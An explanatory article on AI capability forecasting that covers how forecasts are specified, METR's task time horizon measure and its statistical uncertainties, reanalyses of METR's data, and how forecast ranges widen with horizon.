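# Forecast horizons and probability ranges in AI capability forecasting

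## What does a forecast of AI capability state?

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or of when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories plan around these estimates. Some forecasters fit a line to past measurements and extend it. Others poll experts or pool the guesses of many people, and many published forecasts combine measurement with judgement.

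Forecasts of AI capability often come from the same few sources. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it started in 2023 to give the public outside evaluations of leading AI models. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks models' test results and checks whether the trends have sped up or slowed. The AI Futures Project, best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes dated forecasts and revises them every few months. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine many people's predictions and reward accuracy through scores or market prices.

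### The parts of a complete forecast

A forecast of AI capability that someone could check might read: "As of 5 December 2026, there is a 70% probability that by 31 December 2027 a publicly available model will score at least 80% on version 2 of a named programming test, according to the test's maintainers, provided that they still run it." It states a target, a rule for deciding whether a model has reached it, a date, a probability, an assumption and the day on which the forecaster made it. Nobody could mark "AI will be doing programmers' jobs by 2029" right or wrong, because it leaves out which jobs, how well AI must do them and who decides. It also doesn't give the speaker's degree of confidence.

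Small changes in how a forecast defines its target can move the predicted date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year gap must come from the wording. Other gaps reflect real delays, because a capability can exist inside one company well before it appears in widely used products, and its effect on wages or productivity may come later still. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

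Forecasting platforms need a deciding rule that a stranger could apply, but writing one narrows the capability being forecast. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier, because a narrower capability is easier to achieve. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. The concept is clear, but outsiders would have trouble agreeing on the month in which the preference changed, because no company is likely to try either option.

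Costa (2026) explains in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a forecast based on a trend also needs an axis for measuring progress, such as calendar time or the computing power used in training, and a threshold on the measured quantity that represents the target. Costa also argues that the forecast is only as stable as the test behind it, which is why the example above includes "version 2".

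A forecast also needs a date, because forecasters may revise their estimates and an undated quotation could refer to any of them. In *Prediction Intervals*, the statistician Chris Chatfield (1998) calls it essential to state both when a forecast was made and how far ahead it reaches. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the AI Futures Project team, gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November the whole team thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

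### Two meanings of "horizon"

A forecast horizon is the time between the day a forecast is made and the day it is about, such as twelve months or three years. METR uses "horizon" in an unrelated sense. Its task time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled human's time, that a particular model should complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% version, which METR reads off a curve of the model's success rate against human completion time.

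A two-hour task time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% task time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

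METR's tasks make up a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve even its hardest tasks. After that, a top score shows only a model's minimum ability. This is a particular problem for forecasters. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* remarked in 2025 that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of 2027's models, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) presents METR's latest measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these measurements use a new set of tasks, some of them far longer and more open-ended than before.

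### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, then after *t* months the quantity has multiplied by 2^(*t*/*d*). A quantity that doubles every six months is four times as large after a year and eight times as large after eighteen months.

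Growth like this is hard to see on an ordinary chart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's figures for five models: GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds, GPT-4 at 4 minutes, o1 at 40 minutes, GPT-5 at 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. On a chart with one centimetre per hour, Opus 4.6 is at 12 centimetres and GPT-5 at 3, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are both within a millimetre of the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height. At one centimetre per doubling, GPT-4 is 3 centimetres above GPT-3.5, o1 is 3.3 above GPT-4, GPT-5 is 2.2 above o1, and Opus 4.6 is 2 above GPT-5. Exponential growth over time appears as a straight line on such an axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

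Stating growth as a doubling time makes differences look smaller than they are. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on METR's early-2026 figures, puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Over three years, the slower rate gives a factor of about 35 and the faster one a factor of 1,000.

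Doubling times can also be used to calculate how much a forecast depends on its threshold. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% task time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings. At the four-month doubling time he was using by then, this change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier on a plain exponential trend.

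By August the same team was unsure which task time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer a different leading indicator, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A leading indicator is something measurable today that they expect to move before the capability of interest, or together with it.

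### Four kinds of range

Suppose a test measures the longest program, in lines of code, that a model can write without an error. Thirteen models have come out over the past two years, one every two months, the last one today. A straight line fits their scores well on a logarithmic axis. This trend doubles every six months and is at 1,000 lines of code today, so it will reach 4,000 in twelve months. Individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. The example is invented, but the first three ranges below follow from it by standard formulas.

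| Range for twelve months ahead | What it is a range for | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence interval | the height of the trend line | 2,200 to 7,100 |
| 90% prediction interval | the score of one new model | 1,700 to 9,400 |
| 90% credible interval | the height of the trend line, given the data and one forecaster's prior beliefs | 1,900 to 4,400 |
| A forecaster's own 5% and 95% quantiles | the score of one new model, with everything the forecaster can think of | 1,500 to 30,000 |

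Thirteen noisy points do not determine the slope of the line exactly, so the confidence interval gives a range of plausible doubling times, from 5 to 7.5 months. The "90%" means that if someone could rerun history many times and calculate an interval from each run, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true value, as SAS's *Forecasting Step* explains for the general case. This holds only if growth follows a straight line on the logarithmic axis.

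A new model will not land exactly on the line, even if the line is right. The prediction interval allows for that. Measured in doublings, the two half-widths are

$$1.8 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{13} + \tfrac{24^2}{728}} = 0.84 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.8 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{13} + \tfrac{24^2}{728}} = 1.23$$

where 1.8 is the multiplier for 90% with so few points, 0.5 is the scatter, 24 is the distance in months from the middle of the data to the target date, and 728 measures how widely the release dates spread. The extra 1 under the second root is the new model's own scatter. It can easily outweigh the rest. A University of Texas teaching page, *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed*, works through one dataset in which the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6 to 7.6 and the 95% prediction interval from 5.1 to 9.1. A reader who takes the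 first for the second will be surprised far too often.

A forecaster who wants a credible interval might start from a belief, based on other tests, that the doubling time is around eight months, with about two-thirds of her probability between 7 and 9.5 months. Combining that belief with the thirteen scores, and taking the scatter as known, lowers her best estimate for the line from 4,000 to 2,900. Given her assumptions, she can say that the line has a 90% probability of being between 1,900 and 4,400, a statement the confidence interval does not permit. Her range is narrower because she has added information, though that information may not be good. If she had started with no opinion about the doubling time, her range would have been close to the confidence interval.

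The last row doesn't come from a formula. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so this forecaster sees a 5% chance of a score under 1,500, a 5% chance of one over 30,000 and, say, an even chance of one over 4,500 (the median). The range is lopsided because he considered things the line leaves out, such as a new training method, a shortage of chips or a flaw in the test.

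Published ranges are not always labeled with the kind of uncertainty they cover. Lee notes that METR's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers uncertainty about an existing model and makes no allowance for the future. Chatfield points out that if each month of next year has a 95% prediction interval, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much more than 5%. It would be 46% if the misses were independent.

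Forecasts made by any method are judged against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. For ranges, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If 12 out of 20 outcomes fall inside someone's 90% intervals, the coverage is 60%, and the intervals were too narrow. Because waiting for outcomes takes years, forecasters also run backtests, in which they apply a method to the data available at an earlier date and compare the result with what followed.

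### How capable by then, or when this capable?

A forecaster can ask how capable the best model will be at a given time, such as December 2027, or when a model will first reach a given level, such as writing 8,000 lines without an error. On the invented trend, 8,000 lines is three doublings away, or eighteen months. From the same starting point, reaching that level would take 15 months with a doubling time of 5 months, and 22.5 months with a doubling time of 7.5 months.

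If the quantity is a record, meaning the best score so far, a forecast of the score at a given date has to agree with a forecast of the date a given score is reached. The probability that the record is at least 8,000 in eighteen months is the probability that some model reaches 8,000 within eighteen months. A forecaster who puts this at 30% can't consistently give fifteen months as the median arrival date, because that implies at least a 50% chance by then. The score may also never be reached. A forecaster who gives that a 20% probability has no 90% quantile to report, because they give only an 80% chance to the score being reached at any date.

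Milestone forecasts often give a probability for a single cut-off date instead of a range of dates. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This range is for the probability of one event and doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread over later years.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

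A projection is what follows if stated conditions hold. "If the doubling time stays at six months, the line will reach 4,000 in a year" is arithmetic, and it would still be correct if progress stopped next week. A projection becomes a forecast when somebody says how likely the condition is. The November update contains two projections and a forecast. Extrapolating staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027. Neither calculation allows for automation speeding up progress further. The team forecasts that the milestone will likely arrive in 2027, a judgement they reached after looking at these projections and other evidence.

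Even that forecast is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a slowdown comes, the forecast no longer applies and can't be judged right or wrong. Readers who want an unconditional probability have to weight both cases by how likely they are. If the chance of reaching some milestone by a given date is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, then the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The condition matters here because the same update urges the industry to pause or slow down.

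A scenario is a connected story of how events could go. Its author need not think it likely, and a long, detailed story almost never is, because every added detail can only lower the probability of the whole. Sarma and colleagues compare the use of scenarios with defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency because it is plausible and would be serious, without first agreeing on its odds. They recommend treating forecasts of human-level AI in much the same way. A scenario with dates can also be compared with actual progress. Lifland and colleagues make this comparison for *AI 2027* and, by their reading of METR's estimates for Anthropic, AI is now speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

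## How precisely can a current model's ability be measured?

A forecast that extends a trend from today's best model inherits the error in that model's score. METR's task time horizon is the best case to study, because METR publishes its data and outsiders have reanalysed it several times. Much of the argument is about METR's estimate of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If task time horizons double every four months, a forecast that starts from 5.3 hours will put every later milestone about five months later than one that starts from 12 hours, and a forecast that starts from 66 hours will put it about ten months earlier. A trend line through many models averages out only the part of this error that differs from model to model.

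### From timed tasks to a curve

METR tested Opus 4.6 on a suite of 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Like the original suite of Kwa, West and colleagues, it has three parts: 66 very short software tasks, some of which take a person about a second; 157 longer tasks from a collection called HCAST; and five AI research engineering problems from RE-Bench. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models.

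A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2.5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Most of the longest tasks are in this group. When METR (2026) announced the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

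Each AI model attempts every task about six to eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task of length *t*, and METR chooses *h* and *β* to best fit the model's results. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% task time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *β* = 0.6 and *h* = 12 hours, the model succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 60% of 6-hour tasks and 70% of 3-hour tasks.

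Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives

$$\text{80\% horizon} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Two models with the same 50% task time horizon can have quite different 80% horizons. If *h* is again 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours when *β* is 0.6 and about 2.1 hours when *β* is 0.8.

### What the interval covers

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates what would have happened with a different draw of tasks. It picks task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then picks tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It fits the curve to the resampled results, records *h*, and repeats the process many times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the *h* values. Picking whole families matters because a model that solves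 one task in a family will often solve similar ones too, so ten similar tasks provide less information about the model than ten unrelated ones.

The interval therefore covers chance variation in which tasks METR included and in how individual attempts turned out. It doesn't cover errors in the assumed shape of the curve or in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. It also doesn't cover the effect of the scaffold or the limit on how much text the model may produce, although a different setup might have improved the same model's results. It applies only to tasks like METR's, which may not resemble real work.

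Estimates of a current model's time horizon have wide intervals. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original time-horizon study, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

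The interval for Opus 4.6 is also lopsided, extending a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and a factor of 5.5 above it. To find the length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. But the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Lee reported that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in it. Some of the bootstrap's random draws omit most of the long tasks that the model failed. In those draws, the fitted curve is still above 50% where the data end, and *h* comes from extending the curve to lengths for which METR has no tasks. This is how the upper end can reach 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. If a model passed every task, the data would fit any large value of *h* and the interval would have no upper end. The lower end is more certain because the suite has many tasks that take a few minutes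 to a few hours.

Adding long tasks makes measurements more precise. With the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since moved to a newer set of tasks.

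### Choices in the analysis

Analysing METR's data involves several choices that a statistician could reasonably make differently. Alexander Barry tested many of the alternatives in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. The table gives the size of the main effects.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% task time horizon | Effect on 80% task time horizon |
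|---|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep curves | down by up to 20% for recent models | generally up |
| Using other curve shapes | down by up to 35% for recent models | up by as much as 100% |
| Using private tasks only | down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | down for most recent models |
| Correcting for noise in human times | down perhaps 30% for the best models (possible range 0–60%) | up perhaps 20% (possible range 0–50%) |
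| Capping all task lengths at 8 hours | down 10–15% for recent models | little change |

The first row reflects a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March. Its fitting procedure used regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model can do most of the tasks, so a shallower curve through the same results falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR had therefore been overstating the 50% figures for the strongest models.

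The shape of the fitted curve affects the estimate because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve that fits the longer tasks well leaves almost no room for failure on a ten-second task. The fitting procedure gives great weight to results that are nearly impossible under the curve, so a few such failures flatten the entire curve. To show this, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, yet its 50% task time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% figure almost doubled to over 2 hours. Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including one that multiplied all the success probabilities by 0.995 to allow for occasional slips. A logistic curve with the same *β* for every model was the most accurate at predicting results on task families not used in the fitting.

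About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. This improvement does not seem to come from having seen the answers in training, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar problems elsewhere. Barry explains the drop by the shortage of long tasks, which lets a handful of them move the result by hours.

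The noise in human times is harder to deal with. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of 4. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones METR overestimated. A model that solves a "16-hour" task may really have solved a 10-hour one.

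Since the noise in the data can't be removed, Barry added more to see how it changed the results. Adding noise tended to raise the estimate for Opus 4.6, and extrapolating back to zero noise gave 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the estimate.

Barry concluded that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside METR's interval, and that task selection is still the largest source of error. But nearly all of these changes lower the 50% figure for the best models, and their effects can add up. Correcting for noise and using only private tasks gives 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, almost exactly the lower end of the interval. Judging by these choices alone, 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low.

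### Human minutes and AI difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Their spline can rise at any rate but never fall. Barry had already tried a separate spline for each model, without success. Nguyen and Fithian used one spline for all 26 models, so every model's results help to determine its shape.

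The fitted spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so half-hour tasks in METR's suite are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the spline wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation. They split the task families into five groups, fitted each method to four of them, and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They compared two versions of their method with the same-*β* logistic curve that had done best in Barry's tests. One version used the shared spline alone. The other also gave each task its own difficulty and accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts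 at a task to end the same way. Both versions predicted better than the logistic curve on all 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. All the measures use the same predictions, so they aren't independent confirmations. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

The improvement came mainly from models with task time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the spline changes the history of the trend more than the starting point of a forecast. The spline also leaves open what happens beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian see no particular reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate.

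They also found that METR's chart may measure something slightly different from its label. Their fuller method gives each AI model a general ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched it almost perfectly, and more closely than the time horizons they had estimated. Someone who doubts that "12 hours" means much could still accept the chart as a ranking of the models by ability, with reasonable spacing between them.

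They also found that a model passed all or failed all of its attempts at a task in 83% of cases. The share would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, as the logistic method assumes. METR would therefore gain much more precision from running a model once on each of eight tasks than from running it eight times on one task.

### The 50% threshold

METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused some alarm on social media in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objected that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar. He considers unreliability the central problem of generative AI, and a chart of 50% success rates doesn't address it. He also disputed that Mythos had "broken" the chart by running out of tasks. He argued that this was true only at the 50% level, and that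 METR's existing tasks would still be hard enough if the required success rate were 80% or 95%.

The figures support Barry's point that 80% time horizons are much lower than 50% ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Barry's results imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is in the middle of METR's range of task lengths.

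METR's measurements suggest that reliability has improved, with very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models a year before Opus 4.6, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. Opus 4.6 could complete somewhat longer tasks 80% of the time.

However, METR calculates the 80% figure from the same *h* and *β* as the 50% figure instead of measuring it separately, and Kwa points out that this can produce odd results. If a model improves on the hard tasks that it solves only a fifth of the time, its curve becomes shallower and its 80% task time horizon can go down. Statisticians also disagree about whether the published 80% figures are too low or too high. Most of Barry's alternative curves give higher figures, but Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that the published ones are about ten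 times too high, because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty.

Marcus is right that there are no data for time horizons at 95% or 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% task time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task lengths, more than METR's current suite has in total. Almost all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% task time horizon would come out as zero. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look like the trends at 50% and 80%, but it hasn't been able to check.

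People also fail at some of METR's tasks, so a model's success rate could be compared with theirs instead of with a fixed 50%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, estimates the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the curve for METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. According to Kwa, however, the testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which makes people look less reliable than they are and makes it too easy for a model to match them.

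### Errors that all models share

In METR's formula, only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters. If every human time in the data were twice as long as it should be, every model's task time horizon would also be doubled. On a logarithmic chart, all the points would be too high by the same distance, so the doubling time would not change.

Several of the disputes about METR's method concern errors of this kind. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), criticises the human testers as a very small and biased sample. METR says its times are probably too long for people who already know a project well, because the testers come to each task with little background. Kwa adds that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers, and that using the ordinary mean would make the average times about 25% longer. These issues affect what "12 hours" means much more than they affect how fast the figure is growing.

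*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, treats each human time as uncertain and carries the uncertainty through to the task time horizons and then to the doubling times. Random errors in the human times widen the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error, with all the human times wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, would have a larger effect, changing the task time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

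ErnestScribbler also counted the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. If someone gives up after five hours, the task would have taken them longer than that. Including these attempts raises the task time horizons by 28–47%, enough to offset much of the reduction that Barry found. This increase may be too large, since many of the failures had nothing to do with a task's length.

Shared errors also make comparisons between models more precise. Every model faces the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers all their scores together. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good. However, Kwa says the error bars for comparisons are only a bit smaller than those for individual models, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

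Other errors affect some models more than others. Opus 4.6's success on RE-Bench raised only its own score. The choice of curve matters most for models near the limit of the suite, and a poor scaffold can hold back a single model. Errors that grow with task length are a particular problem for forecasters because they can distort the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. If the experts who estimated the lengths of the longest tasks guessed too high, progress has been slower than it shows. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

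Such an error distorts the estimated doubling time more over a short period than over a long one. By Lee's rounded figures, the best task time horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was only 6 hours, the doubling time becomes 5.4 months. But over the six months from GPT-5, which had a horizon of 3 hours, to Opus 4.6, the same correction changes the doubling time from three months to six.

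## How fast does uncertainty grow with the forecast horizon?

A small error in the doubling time hardly affects a forecast for next month, but it can make a forecast for three years from now badly wrong. An error in today's level shifts the forecast by the same factor at any horizon. How quickly a range should widen depends on the relative sizes of these errors and on whether a surprise in one model's score carries over to the next model. The calculations below assume that growth stays exponential at a constant underlying rate, so their ranges are minimums.

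### Level, slope and scatter

On a logarithmic scale, the score of a model released *τ* months from now is a straight line plus an error:

$$\log_2 H(\tau) = a + \frac{\tau}{d} + e$$

Here *a* is the height of the trend line today, *d* is the doubling time and *e* is the new model's distance from the line, all on a scale where one unit is one doubling. If the errors in the level and the slope are independent, the variances add up:

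$$\text{error variance} = \sigma_a^2 + \tau^2\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

where *σ_b* is the standard error of the slope, 1/*d*. Only the slope term grows with the horizon. In practice a steeper line through the same points also tends to end higher, so errors in slope and level partly reinforce each other and the total is somewhat larger.

Jonas Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. That implies about 7-fold growth over twelve months (2.8 doublings), or 5-fold to 9-fold across the interval.

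| Months ahead | Growth with a 4.3-month doubling time | Range from the slope alone | Range with level and scatter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7-fold | 5 to 9 | 2.5 to 19 |
| 24 | 48-fold | 26 to 90 | 15 to 150 |
| 36 | 330-fold | 130 to 850 | 90 to 1,300 |

The last column adds two errors, each of one doubling either way. The first is in the estimate of today's level, because METR (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a model's estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The second is scatter, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, as in the invented programming test earlier. At twelve months these two errors account for nearly all the uncertainty, so a forecaster who quoted "5 to 9" for the next model would leave out most of it. The error from the slope grows by about 0.45 doublings a year and takes a little over two years to match either of the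 others.

### From levels to dates

The same ranges look much smaller when expressed as dates. A 100-fold rise takes 6.6 doublings, which is 29 months at the central estimate and 25 to 34 months across the interval. Even the range of 130 to 850 spans only 2.7 doublings, so uncertainty in the slope alone shifts the date of a 330-fold rise by about a year, from month 31 to month 43.

If today's true level is half the estimate, the forecast date for every target, near or far, becomes later by one doubling time, or 4.3 months. With a slower trend, the same error causes a longer delay because each doubling takes longer.

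One of Moss's results shows this on a larger scale. An 80% task time horizon can refer to tasks of average difficulty for their length, or to tasks picked at random, which include some unusually hard ones. Moss puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21.1 minutes for average tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. These differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, which should make the forecast dates about 20 months later. Under exponential growth, switching to random tasks delays the mean date by 20 months for both a one-month horizon (from February 2029 to October 2030) and a 125-year horizon (from December 2032 to August 2034).

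Errors in the slope make distant dates less certain than near ones. For a one-month horizon at 50% success, Moss's 95% range runs from March 2028 to May 2029. For a 125-year horizon, the range is twice as wide, from June 2031 to October 2033.

Moss thinks all these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats METR's human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that treating them as exact has little effect on the doubling time. The assumption that models scatter around a fixed line is a more serious problem.

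### Shocks that carry over

If a new training method puts one model a doubling above the trend line, developers would probably keep using the method, and later models would start from the higher level. A forecaster who assumes a fixed line treats every such surprise as temporary and expects the next model to be back on the line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, allow for this with a random walk with drift. They studied the costs of technologies, and *y* is the logarithm of a cost:

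$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift *μ* is the average change per step, and *n* is a random shock with mean zero and variance *K*². Each step starts from where the last one ended, so the effect of each shock is permanent.

The forecaster doesn't know *μ*. She estimates it as the average of the last *m* changes, written *μ̂*, and extends the latest value by *τ* steps at that rate. Her error is

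$$\tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

An average of *m* independent shocks has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying it by *τ* multiplies the variance by *τ*². The sum of the *τ* future shocks has variance *τK*². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add up to

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With six past steps, this gives:

| Steps ahead | Future shocks (× *K*²) | Error in the slope (× *K*²) | Total (× *K*²) | Typical error (× *K*) |
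|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.5 |

The two parts are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. At much shorter horizons the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, and at much longer ones it grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, and six steps are too few to estimate it precisely. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With six steps, a 95% range extends 2.6 typical errors either way instead of 2.

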